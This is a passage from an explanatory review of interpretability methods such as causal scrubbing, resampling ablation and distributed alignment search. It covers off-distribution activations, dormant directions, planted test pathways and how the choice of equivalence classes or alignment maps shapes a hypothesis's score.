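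The argument extends to nearly every other shape. If no swap leaves the natural region, a natural activation stays inside it as its coordinates are replaced one at a time, each with any value that coordinate takes on some input. The region must therefore contain every combination of those values, and the only convex shape that does is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

This theorem applies to resampling because every replacement value comes from a real input. It shows that enough swaps will produce an unnatural state, but not how often a swap does so. If the natural activations are spread evenly over the disc, a random swap lands outside it only about 9% of the time.

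Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The methods were Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders and mean-difference patching. Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with an approximate reconstruction, while mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs.

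Grant and colleagues mainly measured the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from a natural sample than a second natural sample was. These methods average activations or learn what to change, so the measurements don't show how far plain resampling moves a network's activations. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the three methods are invalid.

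### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution a divergence. For many claims, a divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, suppose the next layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W. If v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to h has no effect.

A divergence can also be harmless when the change does reach later layers. Suppose one coordinate is 1 on short sentences and 3 on long ones, and a later layer uses only its sign. Putting the 1 into a run on a long sentence may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the sign is still positive, so the output stays the same.

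A divergence is pernicious if it produces misleading behaviour, for instance by activating a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small circuit that receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each unit outputs 0 if its result is negative. The circuit adds the three outputs and outputs "A" if the total is positive and "B" otherwise. Each answer has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to the B activations, which should turn them into A activations.

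| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A. The first works through u₃, which is inactive on every natural activation, and the second works through u₁, which the network also uses to recognise one of the natural A activations. The same intervention therefore uses a hidden pathway on one input and an ordinary unit on another.

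Grant and colleagues attribute the whole effect to divergence, because the total falls to 0 when they move the patched activations to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. But that point is the average of the two, and the circuit doesn't output A there either, so the fall to 0 is weak evidence about how the second patch works.

Resampling can activate u₃ too. Replacing the first number in the activation (0, 1, 1, 0) with the 1 from the other A activation gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which sets u₃ to 1. The answer is still A, so a test that checks only the answer won't detect the problem.

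Another of their examples shows how resampling can make a false hypothesis look correct. A network computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½(h₃ + h₄)

and answers according to the sign of y. On natural inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. The base activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The output now matches the source's answer, as it would if h₂ carried the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

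Whether this result is misleading depends on the claim. It correctly shows that changing h₂ can control the answer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network normally uses h₂ to decide. A change v with Wv = 0 does not affect a claim about the whole matrix multiplication, but it can alter individual terms in the sum, which can mislead a researcher studying a single weight.

Some effects of a divergence appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the three-unit circuit with a third answer, C, whose score increases with both u₃ and a signal from the context. The first patched activation gives the expected answer, A, when that signal is 0.5, but it gives C when the signal is 0.9, although no natural activation would. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is infeasible.

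### The dispute over dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how DAS can find a hidden pathway. The direction it learns may combine two directions that do nothing separately. One, called disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the other, called dormant, can affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

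Their toy network copies a number x. It stores the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the number to the output. Suppose x is 1 on the base input and 5 on the source input. Swapping along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The intervention produces the source's answer without changing h₃. The variation in h₁ determines the size of the swap, which changes the output through h₂.

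Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Part of the circuit signals whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. This block has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output. They also found a direction for the signal in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

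The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the preference disappears on average, and above 100% it reverses.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference, MLP block | Reduction in preference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
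| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, the "disconnected part" is the part that the three main name-copying heads don't use.)

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the disconnected part was removed, as the toy example predicts, but the residual-stream direction did not. When the researchers repeated the search on a block with random weights, they found an even stronger direction. They concluded that such a direction exists because of the block's position in the network, not because of anything the block has learned. Any unused MLP block between two parts that communicate could therefore contain one.

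This result is about a learned direction. When whole activations are swapped instead, as in the last row of the table, the MLP block appears to contribute nothing, which matches the earlier work. Swapping the whole activation moves the disconnected and dormant parts together, so it doesn't turn variation in one into a change in the other.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects are facts about the geometry of a network's activations, and that interpretability methods should be able to discover them.

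They first apply the test to the toy network's h₃, which everyone agrees is a good direction. Part of h₃ is also disconnected in the technical sense, because changes to h₂ and h₃ can cancel in the output. Without that part, swapping the rest of h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the good direction.

This calculation depends on not rescaling what remains of the direction. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to unit length, which brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it makes the loss smaller. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this toy network, because the illusory direction then also gives 5. The network has a single output, so both directions leave the same remainder. The test can distinguish them in GPT-2's MLP block because it has many outputs.

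Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction had an IIA of only 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They reproduced this figure and an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream. They object to measuring the reduction in preference because it can be large even when behaviour barely changes. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured reduction is about 50%.

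That example is less relevant to GPT-2, which usually has a strong preference. If the odds are 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, a 46.7% reduction in the log odds leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one part of a circuit in which several parts carry the same signal. But a researcher who judged hypotheses by IIA would have rejected the MLP direction, so the experiment doesn't show that DAS users would be misled in practice.

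The two groups also disagree about a second experiment, which used DAS to make a larger GPT-2 model output Rome instead of Paris as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This worked for many pairs of facts, but the researchers trained each direction on one pair and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may just produce the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

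Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP block might instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, as h₁ and h₂ do in Grant and colleagues' example. They consider this less likely because the same effect appears with random weights and because it would be surprising if every such block contained two signals that cancel almost exactly. The dispute was hard to resolve partly because nobody knew for certain which mechanism the model was using.

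### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding their own hidden pathways to models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after one such as "The king from Paris said that".

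Each planted unit computes

a = u·x − b, or 0 if that is negative.

Here x is the input to a later MLP block, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore inactive on all of those prompts, but an intervention can activate it by pushing x further along u. To find out whether a successful intervention depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

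Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural activations could identify interventions that worked for the wrong reason. Neither distance to the nearest natural activation nor distance from the local natural region scored above 0.62 on any task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that the interventions that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked for the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change in activations change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

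This is a problem for any rule that accepts an intervention because the altered activation looks normal. Distance did better when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions, but researchers mostly use the successful ones as evidence.

Their alternative looks at what happens later in the network. They record the range of values that each later MLP neuron takes on natural prompts with the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears:

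loss = (preference before clamping − preference after) / typical natural preference.

A negative loss counts as zero. Suppose the typical preference is 4 and an intervention produces a preference of 3 for "she". If clamping turns this into a preference of 2 for "he", the loss is (3 + 2) / 4 = 1.25. A loss this large means the intervention depended heavily on later neurons taking values outside their natural range.

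The clamping test scored 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. These scores are high partly by design, because clamping directly reverses that effect. Liu and Chen also planted pathways that act through 128 neurons while keeping each one within its range, so that only the combination is unnatural. On these pathways, the test scored 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models.

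A version that first moves the later activations towards natural combinations scored 0.73–0.85 on in-range pathways in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the pronoun task, it scored 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. The in-range pathways resemble the example of u and v, two copies of a bit that each look normal on their own even when they disagree. Resampling creates this kind of state, so the cases that matter most for causal scrubbing are also the hardest to detect.

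### How often DAS uses a planted pathway

DAS often found the planted pathways when Liu and Chen trained it on the modified models. For the three kinds of pathway that push neurons outside their ranges, the table gives the share of DAS's successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference.

| Model | Pronoun task | Verb task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
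| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS succeeded on 87–91% of examples in GPT-2's pronoun task, so its accuracy would not have warned the researcher. Wu and colleagues' objection to the 4.2% result therefore doesn't apply. But the planted pathways were easy to exploit, so the table shows what DAS can do when such a pathway exists, not how often one exists in an ordinary model. DAS used in-range pathways much less often, in 6–25% of its successes on the pronoun task.

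Liu and Chen largely prevented the problem in GPT-2 by adding a penalty to the DAS objective. The penalty grows as activity in later MLP blocks moves away from natural activity for the predicted answer. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied on the pathways fell from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7% with the penalty, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. They didn't test the penalty on the larger models.

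The penalty helped much less when DAS could not use the directions most likely to carry the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its successes still relied on the pathways. The penalty can steer DAS towards the model's own mechanism only if DAS can find that mechanism.

Grant and colleagues had tried a different penalty, which pulls the altered activation itself towards natural ones. In the Alpaca price task, it reduced divergence without lowering IIA. They warn that the penalty isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen's results on distance give a reason for that warning.

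### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, adding the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had a loss greater than 1.

The most relevant result for resampling is that no such cases occurred among full patches, which replace a whole activation at one word position with the activation from another input. The other interventions averaged activations, used learned directions or exaggerated the size of a swap. A full patch combines only two inputs, whereas a causal scrubbing run can combine dozens, so the result is reassuring about simple swaps but provides little evidence about such heavily mixed states.

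Qwen2.5-7B was an exception when Liu and Chen restricted DAS. They barred the method from using the direction found by ordinary DAS and either the one or the four directions along which activations varied most. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes in one condition and 47 of 155 in the other had a loss greater than 1. On the pronoun task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 did. These interventions drove normally active neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because later layers may also react to the clamping itself.

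DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks in Pythia-6.9B under the same restriction, with one main direction barred, and none of those successes had a loss greater than 1. The real signal may extend beyond the direction that DAS finds first, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

The low rates in unmodified models don't rule out pathways that keep individual neurons within their ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within them. The test also can't detect pathways that run through attention or other positions, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last word position.

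### Interaction effects and the choice of input

Even without a hidden pathway, mixing activations from two inputs can make a part's importance hard to measure. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, study swaps between real prompts, so their results apply directly to resampling. They compare two ways to measure a part's effect on a score:

removal effect = (clean run) − (clean run with the part's activation from the other prompt)

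restoration effect = (other run with the part's activation from the clean prompt) − (other run)

The interaction effect is the removal effect minus the restoration effect. It is zero if the part's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the network. Suppose instead that the output is 1 when two parts are both 1 and 0 otherwise, and that both parts are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the other prompt. Removing one part lowers the output by 1, but restoring it alone doesn't change the output, so the interaction effect is 1.

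Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|interaction| ≤ (change in the part) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature).

The changes are the distances between activations on the two prompts. Curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line, so the interaction is zero if that computation is linear. For each of six GPT-2 heads, the researchers gradually moved the activation from its clean value to its value on the other prompt, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

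Restoration and removal can give very different estimates of a head's importance. For one of the heads that copies the right name in the IOI task, restoration raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removal lowered it by only 0.294. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures' rankings of importance had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the IOI task, the correlation was 0.919 when the other prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

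Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, but they push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit's activations come from another prompt, possibly because the two groups of heads then have conflicting information.

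However, an interaction can be part of the mechanism rather than an error. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, which helps only if other heads use this information. Their restoration effect is close to zero, even though they belong to the mechanism. Researchers can reduce interactions by choosing prompts that are more alike, but this can hide such heads. For example, when the other prompt only swaps the names, it still contains a repeated name, and all four of the circuit's induction heads drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads.

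## How do the equivalence classes decide the verdict?

The choice of prompts to mix affects both how unnatural the network's state becomes and which parts appear to matter. In causal scrubbing, this choice is part of the hypothesis. At each node, the equivalence classes divide the dataset so that each input belongs to exactly one class, and the algorithm swaps activations only within a class.

The equivalence classes determine which combinations of activations occur in the network during the test. They also determine what counts as failure, because a change in behaviour is evidence against the hypothesis only if it follows a permitted swap. A critic can argue that causal scrubbing leaves the off-distribution worry in another form, since the researcher now has to ask whether the inputs in a class are interchangeable instead of whether a replacement value is natural.

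In the bracket-checking experiments, for example, the researchers' rule about the length of replacement strings made the classes smaller, which kept the network out of a strange state.

A low score may mean that the network uses information that the classes leave out, or that the swaps produced a combination of activations that the later layers process badly. Using finer classes will usually raise the score in both cases, so a higher score doesn't show which problem the researcher has fixed.

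### From one class to ten

An invented example shows the range of possible partitions. A network reads a digit from 0 to 9, each equally likely, and always correctly outputs whether it is greater than 3. The score is accuracy. The middle column shows what the replacement preserves about the original digit.

| How the hypothesis groups the digits | Bits preserved | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0 | 0% |
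| Odd or even | 1 | 0% |
| Greater than 4, or not | 1 | 67% |
| Greater than 3, or not | 0.97 | 100% |
| Five pairs: 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 | 2.32 | 100% |
| Each digit by itself | 3.32 | 100% |

With a single class, the algorithm replaces each digit with a random one, and the result is no better than shuffling the labels. With ten classes, it replaces each digit with itself, so any network would pass. The five pairs also pass, because no pair crosses the boundary between 3 and 4. Three hypotheses get a perfect score, but only one groups the digits as the network does.

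Even complete ignorance can score at either end of this scale, depending on how it is expressed as a hypothesis. In a comment on Redwood Research's post, Neel Nanda took the null hypothesis of knowing nothing about a model to be that no two inputs are equivalent, which scores 100%. Chan and colleagues instead express having no idea as the claim that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated, which scores 0%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of how specific the hypothesis is.

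*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls for such a measure, with an emphasis on intermediate steps. A hypothesis that has one node for "sorts the list" is compatible with any sorting algorithm. If a researcher divides that node into the steps of one algorithm, such as quicksort, the test can reject the hypothesis when the network uses another, such as mergesort. Larger classes and more detailed steps both make a hypothesis more specific because they give causal scrubbing more to vary.

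Chan and colleagues prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but don't define specificity. They tentatively suggest limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs. In the digit example, a freely drawn replacement has 3.32 bits of entropy. Preserving whether the digit is greater than 3 leaves 2.35 bits, a reduction of 0.97 bits. A limit of one bit would allow this hypothesis and exclude the five pairs and the ten single digits.

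They add that they haven't thought about the idea much, and it is not obvious how to make it work. Suppose the digit reaches the output by two paths, and the treeified graph gives each path its own copy. Preserving the same feature on both copies takes 1.94 bits, twice as many as before. The second hypothesis is more detailed, yet it uses more of the budget. A workable budget would need a rule for comparing graphs with different numbers of copies and a reason for choosing one limit over another.

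### Features that occur together

The dataset also affects the verdict, because two different concepts can sort its inputs almost the same way. In another invented example, each input contains two bits, a and b. Each bit is 0 half the time, and the two agree with probability q. A node carries b, which is both the network's output and the right answer. The hypothesis is that the node carries a.

The algorithm replaces the node's activation with its activation on another input that has the same a. The output is still right if the two inputs also have the same b. This happens when b agrees with a on both inputs, or on neither, so the scrubbed accuracy is

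q² + (1 − q)².

The unmodified network's accuracy is 1, and shuffling the labels gives 0.5. The share recovered is therefore

[q² + (1 − q)² − 0.5] / 0.5 = (2q − 1)².

| How often a and b agree | Share recovered by the wrong hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% |

The correlation between two such bits is 2q − 1, so the score is the square of the correlation between the feature the researcher named and the one the network uses. At 99% agreement, the wrong hypothesis scores higher than almost any explanation of a trained network in Redwood's experiments. At 100%, the two features define the same classes, so no permitted swap can distinguish them.

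A small dataset makes this worse. If the bits agree 99% of the time, a random sample of 100 inputs has about a 37% chance of containing no disagreement. The wrong hypothesis scores 100% on such a sample.

The dataset thus determines how finely the test can distinguish concepts. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls*, a graph computes whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, and the hypothesis is that it computes whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The test used whole numbers from 1 to 9, for which the two comparisons always agree, so the hypothesis passed with a loss of zero. A dataset that also included negative numbers would have distinguished them, since for x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −3 the first comparison is false and the second is true.

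The post therefore warns that an interpretation is only as reassuring as "the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Two mechanisms that agree throughout the test set may behave very differently elsewhere.

A researcher can respond by building a dataset in which features a and b don't always agree. If they agree only half the time, the wrong hypothesis recovers nothing. The network reaches these states by itself, on real inputs, so the usual worry about interventions doesn't arise. But the researcher is now explaining the network's behaviour on different inputs. Chan and colleagues accept this dependence as part of the method. Induction heads, for example, also seem to respond to tokens that are merely similar to earlier ones, and they respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. The researcher's choice of texts determines whether an explanation has to cover these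 effects.

### Continuous features

A partition works well for features with only a few distinct values. If a feature is continuous, almost every input is the only member of its class, so the hypothesis passes without being tested.

One remedy is to divide the range into bins and treat values in the same bin as equal. Consider a network that copies a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, scored by its squared error. If the hypothesis uses n equal bins, the share recovered is

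1 − 1/n².

Two bins recover 75% and ten bins recover 99%. The network uses the exact number in both cases, so the score mostly reflects how coarsely the researcher described the number. Very narrow bins bring back the original problem. With 100 inputs and 1,000 bins, about 91% of inputs are alone in their bin, and the score will be close to 100% whatever the network does.

Redwood's generalised version of causal scrubbing uses weights instead of bins, but the researcher then has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, much as they had to choose a bin width.

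Weights can also break the preservation lemma, which relies on the classes not overlapping. Suppose a dataset has the values 1, 2 and 3, neighbouring values count as close, and the algorithm chooses evenly among the close values, including the current one. It then replaces 1 with 1 or 2, 2 with any of the three, and 3 with 2 or 3. The value 2 makes up a third of the dataset but 44% of the replacements, so the reference inputs are no longer an ordinary sample.

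A careful choice of weights can correct the proportions, but closeness, unlike equality, isn't transitive. The algorithm draws a new reference input at every level of the graph, so a value of 1 can be replaced by a 2 and then by a 3, even though 1 and 3 don't count as close.

The estimate-and-residual rewrite avoids weights, but the researcher has to choose a formula for the estimate and change the graph to use it.

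### Redrawing the graph

Equivalence classes belong to nodes, and the researcher decides what the nodes are. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that expanding or combining nodes gives different graphs of the same computation. The researcher can make swaps in different places in each graph.

The researcher makes the same kind of choice about which unimportant activations share a random input, and Chan and colleagues explain how to make it part of the hypothesis. The researcher merges the activations that should share an input into a single node, then matches that node with a node of the interpretation whose value is the same for every input. An unimportant part is then one whose equivalence class contains the whole dataset. In the earlier example, where u and v are copies of one bit, merging them keeps them equal, while treating them as separate nodes lets them differ.

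Some rewrites are necessary to state a hypothesis at all. Chan and colleagues give the example of a model whose single neuron represents two independent features, x₁ and x₂. The task is to predict a weighted sum of their squares, and the model computes

(cx₁ + dx₂)² + e.

As drawn, the graph has no separate node for either feature. Multiplying out the square gives

c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂ + e.

The first two terms now represent one feature each. The third is interference, an error caused by the features sharing a neuron. Under the hypothesis, the interference carries no useful information, so the algorithm takes it from a random input. The errors move to different examples, but the average loss stays roughly the same and the hypothesis passes.

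Chan and colleagues regard this as the right result, because the model does represent both features and tolerate the interference. A model that exploited the interference, or compensated for it elsewhere, would lose performance under the same swap, so the rewrite makes it possible to test whether the model tolerates the interference. The drawback is that an explanation of a large model in this style would have to be as large as the model with all its shared neurons expanded.

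Other rewrites can remove the computation that the hypothesis was meant to explain. The graph under test includes the loss, and a perfect model has zero loss on every input. A researcher may therefore replace the whole graph with the constant 0, because the two graphs always give the same result, as required. A hypothesis about the new graph then passes the test even though it contains no claim about the model.

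Chan and colleagues write that, "with some care", rewriting the network's graph let them run the experiments they intuitively wanted to run. This flexibility helps a researcher who knows which claim to test, but it also means that drawing the graph differently might have produced a different score.

### Measuring the classes

A researcher can also try to discover the classes by experiment. *Input Swap Graphs* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a method for testing every swap at one component. For each pair of inputs, the researcher gives the component one input and the rest of the model the other, then measures how much the output changes. The researcher groups inputs that can replace each other with little effect, then looks for a feature that is constant within each group and differs between groups.

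For one of the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the method produced clear groups that mostly matched the name to be copied. A researcher who knew the circuit would have predicted this, but the groups came from the model's responses, not a hypothesis. However, some sentences about a bone were close together even though their names differed, perhaps because the model used the context instead of its usual mechanism. Causal scrubbing under a hypothesis with one class for each name would never have made those swaps, so it could not have revealed this exception.

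The method also found heads that carry the gender of the repeated name, a feature with no obvious use in the task. The method therefore helps with a weakness of causal scrubbing, which cannot detect when classes are too small.

But swaps that leave the output unchanged don't always reveal what a component stores. Conjecture describes a program that adds two numbers, stores the sum and returns only whether it is even. Swapping a stored 4 for a stored 10 doesn't change the output, so the measured classes are "even" and "odd", although the component holds the whole sum. Causal scrubbing would accept the same two classes. That is reasonable for finding which information affects the output, but not for finding what the component represents.

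In another of its examples, swaps work in only one direction. A program multiplies a by b, and the component under study stores b. If a is 0 on one input, b can be replaced with its value from any other input without changing the product. The reverse swap usually changes the product, because a is not 0 on the other input. Equivalence classes cannot represent this difference, because any two inputs in the same class can be swapped in both directions. Causal scrubbing captures part of it at the next node, where it can replace the pair (0, 5) with (0, 9) because both products are 0.

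Measuring the classes still leaves the researcher with other choices. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of inputs, which limits the method to about a hundred examples. Conjecture also restricted the sentences to five names so that each group would be large enough to recognise, and notes that most of its reasoning fails for continuous features. Above all, because the measurements come from swaps, the method will separate two inputs that mean the same thing to a component if mixing them disrupts a later layer. The boundary between them will then look like a difference in meaning.

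### The case for explicit choices

Zero and mean ablation involve similar choices but leave unstated which inputs are interchangeable, so a critic has no specific claim to dispute. A researcher who sets a head to its mean treats every input alike at that head, and the dataset used for the average determines which information survives. In causal scrubbing, the critic can find two inputs in the same class that should not be equivalent and rerun the test with a different partition.

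Chan and colleagues make a similar argument about sampling. A researcher may never have considered whether two unimportant activations should come from the same input, but must decide in order to run the algorithm. They call the resulting predictions "(relatively) falsifiable", and their experiments support this, since the test exposed gaps in two plausible explanations.

A controlled experiment in *Practical Pitfalls* further supports this. The graph adds four digits in a fixed order, starting with the first two. The researchers tested 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Every order gives the same final sum, so only the intermediate nodes can distinguish them. Swapping the first two digits changes no intermediate sum, and the test correctly gave that hypothesis a loss of zero. Other orders had higher losses, which generally rose with the number of intermediate sums the hypothesis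 got wrong. Shuffled labels gave a loss of 68.2. The test worked well here because the digits were independent and the graph was known, two advantages that researchers rarely have with a trained language model.

When these choices are explicit, researchers can also check how much a verdict depends on them. They can make the classes larger or smaller, sample activations together or separately, and repeat the test on data in which correlated features are no longer correlated. A hypothesis that does well in all these tests has much stronger support than one that does well only under a particular partition. The explanation of the bracket checker was not this stable, since its score changed by several points when the researchers changed how they divided and sampled one head's input.

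The same freedom lets a researcher adjust the classes until the score improves. Chan and colleagues expect that nobody working in good faith would propose the most contrived hypotheses that pass, and that a reviewer would notice them. They also report cases where they were unsure which of two reasonable-looking hypotheses was right, including the bracket-checking experiment in which a more detailed hypothesis scored higher.

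## Can a learned alignment make any hypothesis pass?

In causal abstraction, the researcher's main freedom is the choice of alignment map, which determines which activations count as the same value of a variable. Equivalence classes play a similar role in causal scrubbing, but the researcher normally fixes them before the test, whereas DAS searches for a map that makes the hypothesis succeed.

A map more flexible than a rotation can make a hypothesis pass by doing the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

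### A map that does the computation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit that shows how this can happen. The task is hierarchical equality, where the answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The circuit has two internal nodes. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the answer directly from all four items. The output copies D₂.

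Suppose the hypothesis is that the circuit checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. No node records whether the second pair matches, but a map can construct this variable from D₁ and D₂, because the second pair matches exactly when they agree.

Suppose only the first pair matches on the base input, so D₁ is "yes" and D₂ is "no". On the source input, the second pair matches. To swap in that value without changing D₁, the map has to make the two nodes agree, so it changes D₂ to "yes". The circuit then outputs "true", as the hypothesis predicts. Every other swap succeeds too, but only because the map calculates the predicted answer and writes it into D₂.

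All four combinations of D₁ and D₂ occur on ordinary inputs, so checking for unnatural states would not reveal a problem. No rotation could produce the same result, because whether two bits agree is not a linear function of the bits.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves the task, under five assumptions:

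- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one by one. Texts and digital images qualify.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
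- The network solves the task.

The alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. Under these assumptions, every interchange intervention gives the output the algorithm predicts, even when several variables change at once.

A network with four inputs is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the map turns a layer's activations into two coordinates, one for the hypothesis's variable and one spare. It gives input 1 the code (1, 1), input 2 the code (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so it determines whatever value the hypothesis assigns to the variable.

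Swapping the first coordinate from input 3 into a run on input 1 gives the code (3, 1). No input has this code, so the map can send it to any unused activation. The code identifies both inputs and therefore determines the output the hypothesis predicts, so we can choose an unused activation that produces that output. Doing this for each of the 12 codes that combine two different inputs makes the hypothesis pass every test.

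The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry information about earlier variables forward. A small enough change to an activation leaves the output the same, so uncountably many activations lead to each output. Since there are only countably many codes, the map never runs out of unused activations.

In this proof, the map sends mixed codes to activations that neither an input nor a swap at an earlier layer produces. A rule against off-distribution states would therefore block this construction, but not the map for D₁ and D₂, which uses only natural states. So the problem of flexible maps is partly separate from the worry about off-distribution states.

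### Flexible maps on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with three kinds of map. One used the neurons as they are, one was linear (in effect, a rotation), and one was a reversible neural network, whose input can be computed from its output.

The first experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on hierarchical equality. With linear maps, the IIA of the hypothesis that the network checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher could take as evidence about where the network combines the two results. With the reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence disappeared. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

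The results were more extreme on the IOI task. The hypothesis had one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With the flexible map, IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model didn't start learning the task until around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training.

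These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task. A random network can't, so the map must supply much of the computation that produces the right answers.

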